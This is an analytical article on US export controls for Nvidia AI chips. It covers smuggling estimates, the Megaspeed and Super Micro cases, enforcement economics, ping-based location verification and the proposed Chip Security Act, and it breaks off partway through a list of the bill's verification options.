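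The exporters who had misread the licensing rules had some excuse. On 13 May 2025, the day the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS told sellers in its diversion guidance to find out whether a customer had a Chinese parent company. It also told them to warn customers that exports to certain destinations needed a licence, but did not mention that Chinese-owned buyers needed one whatever the destination.

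The number of chips sold in the meantime is uncertain. One unnamed person with knowledge of the supply chain said it could be hundreds of thousands, according to a Reuters report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap "a HUGE problem" because it had let Chinese subsidiaries buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements in place since 2023.

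Under the guidance, genuine data centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations can keep using, storing and servicing the chips they have "until further notice". BIS did not try to get those chips back. If the estimate of hundreds of thousands is right, Chinese companies abroad will keep a large amount of compute. However, BIS did not declare the past sales lawful, and it pointed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

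Sellers now have to trace a buyer's ownership before they ship, as a legal commentary on Mondaq advised. This works reasonably well for subsidiaries of ByteDance or Alibaba, because those companies' corporate structures are largely public. It works less well for a company with local shareholders that was set up to serve Chinese customers, because it may have no Chinese parent.

### When American officials visit

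In an end-use check, BIS officials visit a site to compare it with the paperwork. They may go before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and could use the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. At a data centre, they can match serial numbers to shipping records and interview staff. BIS stations export control officers at a handful of American embassies and consulates to do these checks, and it also sends agents from the United States.

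BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in 2023, a record at the time, but these covered every kind of controlled export, including machine tools and aircraft parts. In early 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. If that officer made two visits a week, they would inspect about a hundred sites a year, many of them unrelated to AI. BIS may have added staff since, but sellers will still have to do most of the checking.

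American officials also have no legal power to enter a building in another country, so they need the host government to agree. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, and Chinese officials come along. After long delays, BIS introduced deadlines in October 2022. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and suspicion. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List. These deadlines give Beijing a reason to cooperate as long as the company wants more American goods, but they would matter less to a company that already had all the chips it expected to get.

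A successful visit establishes where the chips were that day. The operator usually knows the officials are coming and can move the servers afterwards. Officials also cannot tell by looking at a rack who is using it over the network.

### Megaspeed on paper

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, underwent both buyer screening and data centre inspections. It has described itself as an Nvidia partner offering access to H100 and GB200 systems. A US senator asked the Commerce Department to look into whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and in October 2025 Singapore's police said they were investigating the company for possible breaches of domestic law, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report.

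According to its business filings, Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. If almost all of the assets were AI servers, and each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, Megaspeed would have had about 75,000 chips by the end of 2024.

Johnson mentions reports of a much larger figure, $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia. Neither figure is a count of chips delivered, and both could be right if Megaspeed bought most of its chips in the first half of 2025, or if the $12 billion includes orders that Nvidia never filled.

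The company would have had mixed results on BIS's checklist. It has existed since 2015, so it would not have been flagged as a customer formed after October 2022. But it was called 7Road International until March 2023, and its owner, Swiftdata, has existed only since October 2023. Swiftdata is a Singapore company and the listed officers of both firms are Singapore citizens, so a quick search for a Chinese parent would have found nothing.

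A more thorough seller might have asked who was paying for the chips. Megaspeed's cash flow statement for 2024 records less than $1 million spent on investments, though its assets grew by almost $3 billion that year. Presumably Megaspeed got most of the equipment on credit, under leases, or with advance payments from customers. These are all normal ways to finance a data centre, but whoever provided the money might have had a strong claim on the chips.

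It was also hard to tell who ran the company. According to media reports, Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, left as managing director in November 2023, but American investigators interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025.

### What happened in June 2025

According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments (Department of Justice (2026)), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check at the company with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

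Jensen Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because of its own inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. He told Senator Mike Rounds that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look at "some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That may well be true, but Nvidia also knew by then that federal investigators wanted its sales records. It is unclear whether Nvidia would have stopped, or stopped as quickly, because of the inspections alone.

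"Some of the boxes" could hold a lot of computing power. If Megaspeed had 75,000 chips and Nvidia's staff could not see 5% of them, they would have missed 3,750, or about 59 million TPP at H200 performance.

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had claimed that Nvidia counted all of Megaspeed's chips. That claim is hard to reconcile with the customer having boxes it did not want Nvidia to see, unless Nvidia counted the chips at another time.

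### Allegations and answers

No public document establishes that Megaspeed sent chips to China. On 23 November 2026 BIS added it and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion took place, and nobody had reported criminal charges against Megaspeed when Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) appeared the next day. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, so it can act before prosecutors have a case. Even so, 17 months passed between the inspection and the listing. In the meantime, Nvidia had stopped its own sales to Megaspeed by putting it on a "no sell" list, but that list did not legally bind other suppliers.

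Warren also told the December hearing that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly" turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai, and that the Commerce Department had reportedly muzzled the investigators. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Agencies often do this to avoid interfering with prosecutors, so the pause alone is weak evidence that anyone tried to suppress the case. The two departments complained of inaccurate reporting and said they would pursue any criminal conduct.

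Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls and that verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it. It also says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). A full count would help a great deal if outsiders could check it against Nvidia's shipping records. Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions was among the companies BIS listed, denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

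Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore had questioned Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution" (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed. Huang's release does not settle whether Megaspeed broke US export controls, because Singapore enforces its own laws, not other countries' unilateral ones. A company could break US reexport rules without committing an offence in Singapore.

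In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, and said Nvidia would continue to investigate. He also said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. The legal test is stricter, because a company can have "knowledge" without believing that its customer is diverting chips or plans to.

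### The seller's incentives

A company that screens its customers well will lose some sales. Suppose a seller makes $70 million on a $100 million order. The maximum civil penalty, at twice the order's value, would be $200 million. If the seller cared only about that penalty, it would refuse the order only if it thought the chance of paying was above 35%:

$70 million ÷ $200 million = 0.35

The actual chance is usually far lower. When a buyer receives the chips lawfully and diverts them later, BIS generally has to show that the seller knew, and a seller that asks few questions leaves little evidence of what it knew. Nvidia has good reason to be more careful than this sum implies, because it could lose far more than a fine, such as its export rights and its standing in Washington. A small distributor that can close down and start again under another name has less reason to be careful.

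Nvidia dropped Megaspeed even though it was a very large customer, which counts in favour of seller screening. But by then Megaspeed had acquired billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and the Commerce Department had been investigating it since the year before.

The inquiry also has to deal with a conflict of interest involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned in November 2026 over an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. He denies giving her confidential information. The relationship does not show that anyone relaxed the checks on Megaspeed, but it does mean that Nvidia's compliance staff were judging a customer with a personal tie to their chief executive.

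Nvidia could not make Megaspeed open the boxes. A supplier can write inspection rights into a contract, but if the customer refuses, it can only stop selling and has no right to search the premises. Its leverage is strongest while the customer is still waiting for deliveries. The server makers and distributors between Nvidia and the customer may have their own contracts with the customer, and they may not want to share them with Nvidia.

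### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Huang told the committee that Nvidia had created two positions, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. The board has also set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, and the chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. He also mentioned the company's Fleet Intelligence software, which is meant to help detect smuggling.

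These changes could fix a weakness. A compliance chief with enough authority can stop a sale that the sales department wants, and a board committee gives staff somewhere to take concerns about the chief executive. Intelligence work might also reveal a link between a new customer and one that Nvidia has already dropped, which a salesperson looking at one order could easily miss.

But all of these people work for Nvidia or answer to its shareholders, and Huang did not promise independent audits or say that Nvidia would publish its inspection results. The company still sells through server makers and needs the customer's permission to inspect a data centre. Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he offered to share more information with the government.

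BIS cannot enter a data centre in Johor without permission, but it can make access for inspectors a condition of an export licence. For most of the time that Megaspeed was buying chips, BIS had no licence to attach this condition to. It could do so from November 2026, when it extended the licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

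## How many chips have been smuggled and what enforcement does

Analysts have to estimate the number of diverted chips from indirect evidence, and three estimates are widely quoted. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that about 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024. *Diversion and resale*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China.

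An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which has the same TPP as the H200. Epoch's median is therefore about 10.4 billion TPP. A newer B200 counts as a little over two H100-equivalents.

Gigawatts measure electricity, so converting them to a number of chips depends on which chips went to China. At 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H200s. A B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts, but each chip does more than twice the work of an H100, so the same power would run roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a figure of "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, which seems to assume one kilowatt per chip and leaves little or nothing for the rest of the server.

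| Estimate | Period | Figure as published | In H100-equivalents | Range in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 103,000, by Epoch's conversion | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Start not stated, published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | About 1.2 to 2 million, depending on the chips | None stated |

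Much of the gap between the last two estimates comes from the different periods they cover. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000. If smugglers had kept up that pace through October 2026, Epoch's total would be a little over 1 million, not far below the low end of the range converted from gigawatts.

### Extrapolating from known cases

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, a working cloud company buys large quantities and re-exports some of them. CNAS ran the model many times with random values for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and reported a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

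Epoch worked from more cases. It listed allegations from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted that total down for false or overstated claims and up for undetected smuggling. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000: the Super Micro servers, at about 141,000, and Megaspeed, at about 111,000.

The Megaspeed entry is based on an audit in which Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If Nvidia is right, the list's total falls to about 171,000 chips. Epoch's model allows for this by letting the Megaspeed figure go as low as zero.

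The detection rate matters even more. Epoch assumed that journalists and investigators had noticed about 25% of diverted compute, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its lower bound is 10%, and it gives the upper bound as 80% in one place and 60% in another. Suppose 135,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

135,000 ÷ 10% = 1.35 million

135,000 ÷ 25% = 540,000

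135,000 ÷ 60% = 225,000

Epoch's full calculation from known cases is more elaborate but gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, so more data on known cases would not narrow it much.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch made a second estimate using evidence from China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Brokers can advertise servers they don't have, and more than one can advertise the same servers.

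Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, and for most of the period it assumed 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. Because these inputs are so uncertain, the resulting estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents has a wide range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then blended this with the estimate from known cases to get 660,000.

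The two halves agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both and the dealer numbers follow CNAS's earlier model. Epoch cites another estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents, from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk who also started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

Epoch's numbers are higher partly because it assumed the smuggled chips were better. For 2024, it assumed about 83% were H100s or H200s, versus 67% for CNAS, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, it assumed about half were from the newer Blackwell generation.

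### Following production and trade

SemiAnalysis models where AI chips are made and where they go, and consistently finds that more chips leave the supply chain than are reported in data centres outside China. The model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check its estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Some of the missing chips could also be in warehouses or in data centres that SemiAnalysis does not know about.

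*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) provides some supporting evidence from customs data. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending to China. China classifies goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they are shipped next, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server. SemiAnalysis puts their value for 2026 at $11 billion or more.

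It overstates the reliability of this public data by calling it "infallible". The customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, and honest trade through third countries produces the same kind of mismatch. The average price is harder to explain by legal trade. Epoch also found a gap in an earlier period. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have much more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs.

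Counts limited to documented cases are very small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The group said the true volume is almost certainly higher.

### The Super Micro case

The largest criminal case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

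Each man faces three conspiracy charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States carry up to five years each.

Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user, while many of them went on to China. They specifically say that at least $510 million worth was diverted within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch read the indictment as implying that at least half of the servers reached China, and it modelled the value diverted as $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

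When it announced the charges, the Justice Department described two inspections but did not say what first made investigators suspicious. Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected the buyer's purchases. The defendants allegedly prepared for both by setting out thousands of non-working replicas, and security cameras recorded some of the preparations. Epoch notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment.

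The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. A check on electricity might have raised suspicion sooner. Grunewald points out that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

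### Smaller cases and seizures

Other prosecutions involve far fewer chips. Epoch's list includes Hao Global, whose plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch estimates that the alleged operation involved about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A week after the Super Micro indictment, American prosecutors charged three people with trying to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).

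Customs officers sometimes catch shipments in transit. In June 2026, Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars (about $13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two shipments were worth about 1% as much as the servers in the Super Micro case.

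Authorities did better in one Taiwanese investigation, intercepting 56 Nvidia B300 servers because of problems with the paperwork, while 74 others reached China (Morales 2026, *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*). That is an interception rate of 43%, but it covers only one group of alleged smugglers whom the authorities had already found.

### Why a heavy fine may not deter

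A smuggler's financial risk, like a careless seller's, is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. In a hypothetical case, a smuggler buys 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, for a total of $30 million. Epoch reports that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so at the low end the smuggler would receive $45 million. If shipping and middlemen cost $5 million, the profit is $10 million, or $10,000 a chip. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, or $60 million in this case.

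| Chance of paying the fine | Expected fine | Expected result for the smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | Gain of $7 million |
| 10% | $6 million | Gain of $4 million |
| 25% | $15 million | Loss of $5 million |

The deal stops being worthwhile when the chance of paying the fine rises above one in six. If that chance were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $200 million, nearly seven times what the chips cost, to deter the deal.

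Epoch's 25% detection rate may not be enough to deter this smuggler, because Epoch counts a case as detected if a journalist reports it, and many detected smugglers never pay. They may live abroad, or the company that bought the chips may have no money left. If the authorities collect from one detected smuggler in four, a smuggler's chance of paying is about 6%.

The more shipments a smuggler makes, the more likely they are to be caught. A smuggler with a 5% chance of being caught on each shipment has a 64% chance of being caught at least once in 20. Epoch notes that investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace the earlier shipments. Changing front companies reduces this risk, but a new company has to persuade suppliers to trust it with a large order.

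Someone like Liaw, who is 71 and lives in California, has much more to fear from prison than from a fine. Prison is less of a threat to a broker in China who never travels to a country that might arrest him.

Delay weakens deterrence and limits what enforcement can achieve. Prosecutors say servers went to China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the indictment became public and nearly two years before Liaw's trial is due to start. A conviction might deter other smugglers, but it won't bring back the servers or undo the work already done on them.

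### BIS's resources

BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS published its report in June 2025, of which about $55 million was for enforcing export controls of every kind. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

The White House asked Congress for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The software firm SoftwareSeni gives a more recent enforcement budget of $122 million a year on its blog. That is exactly the proposed increase from $191 million to $313 million, so the firm may have mistaken the increase for the enforcement budget.

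BIS has few inspectors abroad, but it gets help from other agencies at home. The FBI's New York office and its counterintelligence division worked on the Super Micro case, and the Justice Department named five prosecutors. This help makes large cases possible, but the government could hardly assign so many people to every shipment of a few hundred chips.

Adding a company to the Entity List takes less work than prosecuting it. BIS listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies in November 2026, which can at least stop the next deliveries to them.

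Companies with a lot to lose also respond quickly to pressure from the US government. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot ship servers already on order. These halts probably prevent more diversion than any single prosecution, but they also keep servers from legitimate buyers.

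### Paying informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would raise the chance of detection by paying people who report violations. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the bipartisan bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it in May 2026. It would still need to pass the House and be signed by the president to become law.

CNAS had recommended a whistleblower programme modelled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. In the invented case above, an informant on those terms would get $6 million to $18 million from a $60 million fine, which could be more than the smuggler's whole profit.

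Large schemes seem especially vulnerable to whistleblowers. The one in the Super Micro indictment allegedly involved company executives, brokers and a logistics firm, and someone working for any of them might have been willing to talk. But whistleblower awards come out of the penalties the government collects, so an accurate report about a shell company with no assets could earn nothing unless it led investigators to someone who could pay.

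### A floor without a failure rate

Epoch calls its tally of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in alleged cases "neither a ceiling nor a floor", because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may not have reached China. A minimum estimate would count only chips confirmed by a court or a plea deal, such as Hao Global's 1,776. Adding the $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro indictment would raise that minimum to about 31,000, assuming the same ratio of value to computing power that Epoch uses for the whole case. Liaw still disputes those charges, but the true total is almost certainly far higher than 31,000.

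Calculating how often safeguards fail requires the number of chips sold under them as well as the number smuggled. Epoch's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled through 2025, counting actual chips rather than H100 equivalents. If the sellers' screening had covered 1 million chips in the countries where smugglers operate, the failure rate would be 47%. If it had covered 5 million, the rate would be 9%. Neither the number sold nor the number smuggled includes sales that a careful distributor turned down.

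Many of the chips in the known cases also went first to countries where the buyer needed no licence. Their diversion is strong evidence against relying on sellers to screen their own customers, but much weaker evidence about how well a licence with strict conditions would have worked.

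## Checking where chips are after they are sold

Location verification, which means confirming where an exported chip is, can involve sending a message that only a working chip can answer. Replica servers like the ones prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case could not answer it, though they may fool a visitor who counts boxes. If chips had to answer every day, their supplier might find out within days that a shipment had gone missing, instead of months later when somebody visited.

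### Timing a reply

Among technical methods, ping-based verification has the most support in Congress. A ping is a short message that tests whether a machine on a network responds. The method needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place.

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends back the result.
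3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the manufacturer has on record.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be, given the time the reply took.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature identifies the chip that replied. The calculation is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

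The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so for a reply that takes 2 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 200 km

The chip must be within 200 km of the landmark. Because some links run through air or space, a cautious verifier could assume signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second. The limit would then be 300 km, however fast the network is.

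### Ruling out China

The result is a maximum distance, because anything that slows the reply makes the chip seem farther away than it is. Cables take detours, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip takes time to sign. Every millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the result. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the queueing delay but not the detours or the signing time.

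Suppose a landmark in Singapore tests the hypothetical data centre in Johor. The two are about 25 km apart, so a perfect reply would take a quarter of a millisecond, but a real one might take 2 milliseconds. That reply would place the chip within 200 km of the landmark, a circle that covers all of Singapore and a good part of southern Malaysia, so the test cannot show that the chip is in the right building or even the right country. But Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,900 km from Singapore, and a reply from there over fibre would take at least 19 milliseconds. Any faster reply rules out Hainan and the rest of the Chinese mainland.

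A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Guangzhou and Hong Kong but also Johor. The chip might have moved to China, or the data centre might have a bad connection.

The test is also harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a landmark in the same city within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that it is not across the border. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles, but somebody has to install and protect them.

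The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes mandatory tracking, argues that location methods can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. The Center's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says that methods in which the device reports its own position are easy to spoof. A timed, signed reply is harder to spoof as long as the secret key stays in the chip, because forwarding the message to a chip farther away can only add delay.

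### Other ways to check

| Method | What it can show | What it depends on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | A particular chip is too close to a landmark to be in China | A secure key, a network connection and a nearby landmark | Chips that are offline |
| On-site audit | Which chips were in the building that day | Access for the auditor | Chips can leave afterwards |
| Owner's attestation | The owner says that it can account for every chip | The owner's honesty and record-keeping | No independent evidence |
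| Fleet software | Which chips are connected, and how they are running | The operator installing the software and leaving it on | An operator who stops reporting |

Audits are the most useful of these methods for a data centre that keeps its computers off the internet for security. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing by an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, gives this as a reason for allowing audits as an alternative to pings. The auditor could also combine the two by bringing a computer to the site and having the chips sign a challenge there, a test that replicas would fail.

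An audit, like an end-use check, is weaker if the operator knows the date. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, correctly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An operator that has diverted half its servers would much prefer an inspection every March to one that could come on any day.

Attestations make most sense for companies such as Microsoft or Amazon, which run their own data centres abroad and could lose a great deal by lying to the American government. They add little when the company signing them is the one whose honesty is in doubt.

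### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this work. Fleet Intelligence is a free service for owners and operators of its data centre chips. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends information to an Nvidia cloud service.

Most of the information concerns maintenance. According to Nvidia, the program reports power use, temperature, errors, how busy each chip is, and the condition of its memory and links. It also lists the operator's chips and checks whether their software is consistent. It can read this information but cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

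Some of these data could help find diverted chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. A chip can also prove its identity and show that its firmware, the basic software built into it, is unaltered. It signs a set of measurements, which Nvidia's servers compare with the expected values daily or on request.

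But this proof, called attestation, works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot cryptographically verify it. If Epoch AI is right about which chips smugglers moved in 2024, attestation, the strongest part of the system, would not have covered most of them.

Nvidia called the service optional when it described the software in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A neocloud is a newer cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes joining the monitoring programme as a condition of official partner status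 for cloud providers in the region.

The software is still voluntary for many owners. Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use it, but the law does not, so Nvidia's leverage over them depends on whether they want more chips.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is far fewer than Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled by the end of 2025. Some of the monitored chips belong to companies that nobody suspects of smuggling, such as the American cloud provider Lambda, which tested the service early. Coverage should grow as Nvidia applies the new requirement, but the companies most likely to divert chips are also the most likely to resist it or buy through someone else.

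### When a chip goes silent

A smuggler who moved a chip to Shanghai would normally stop it from reporting its location, so the usual sign of diversion would be that the reports stop. The chip would still work. Fleet Intelligence can alert the operator to a failure, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a smuggled chip. Nvidia could ask the customer what happened, send someone to check, stop further deliveries or tell BIS.

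Chips can also stop answering for many innocent reasons. Suppose 500,000 exported chips have to answer every day, and 1% fail because of repairs, network faults or software updates. BIS would get 5,000 alerts a day, far too many to investigate one by one. The pattern of failures would help BIS decide which to investigate, because ordinary faults affect a few servers at a time and operators fix them. If all 2,000 chips in the Johor order stopped answering on the same afternoon and stayed silent for a month, BIS would have a good reason to visit.

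Some legitimate owners, including banks and armed forces, keep their computers offline on purpose. If BIS accepts that explanation without a visit, smugglers can use it too, so an exemption for offline sites needs audits.

Tampering is another problem, because the owner has the chip for years and may have skilled engineers. Secure hardware can make tampering expensive but not impossible. The expense still matters, because a smuggler who has to defeat the protection on each chip separately has much more work than one who can defeat it once and use the same method on thousands.

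The checks are most useful against a buyer who takes many deliveries. If the first few hundred servers in the Super Micro case had failed to report, the company could have refused to send the rest. A shell company that places one order and disappears has no later deliveries to lose, so a missed report would mainly help investigators trace it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require such checks. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (bill record in The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters said the bill would carry out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for work on location verification (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

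Lawmakers then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga offered a version as an amendment in June. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members wanted in the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which includes, among other chip measures, new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The House could vote that week.

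The June version, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the details of how a tracking law might work, though negotiators may have changed them since. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The Commerce Department could choose from four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
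- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company or another that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server
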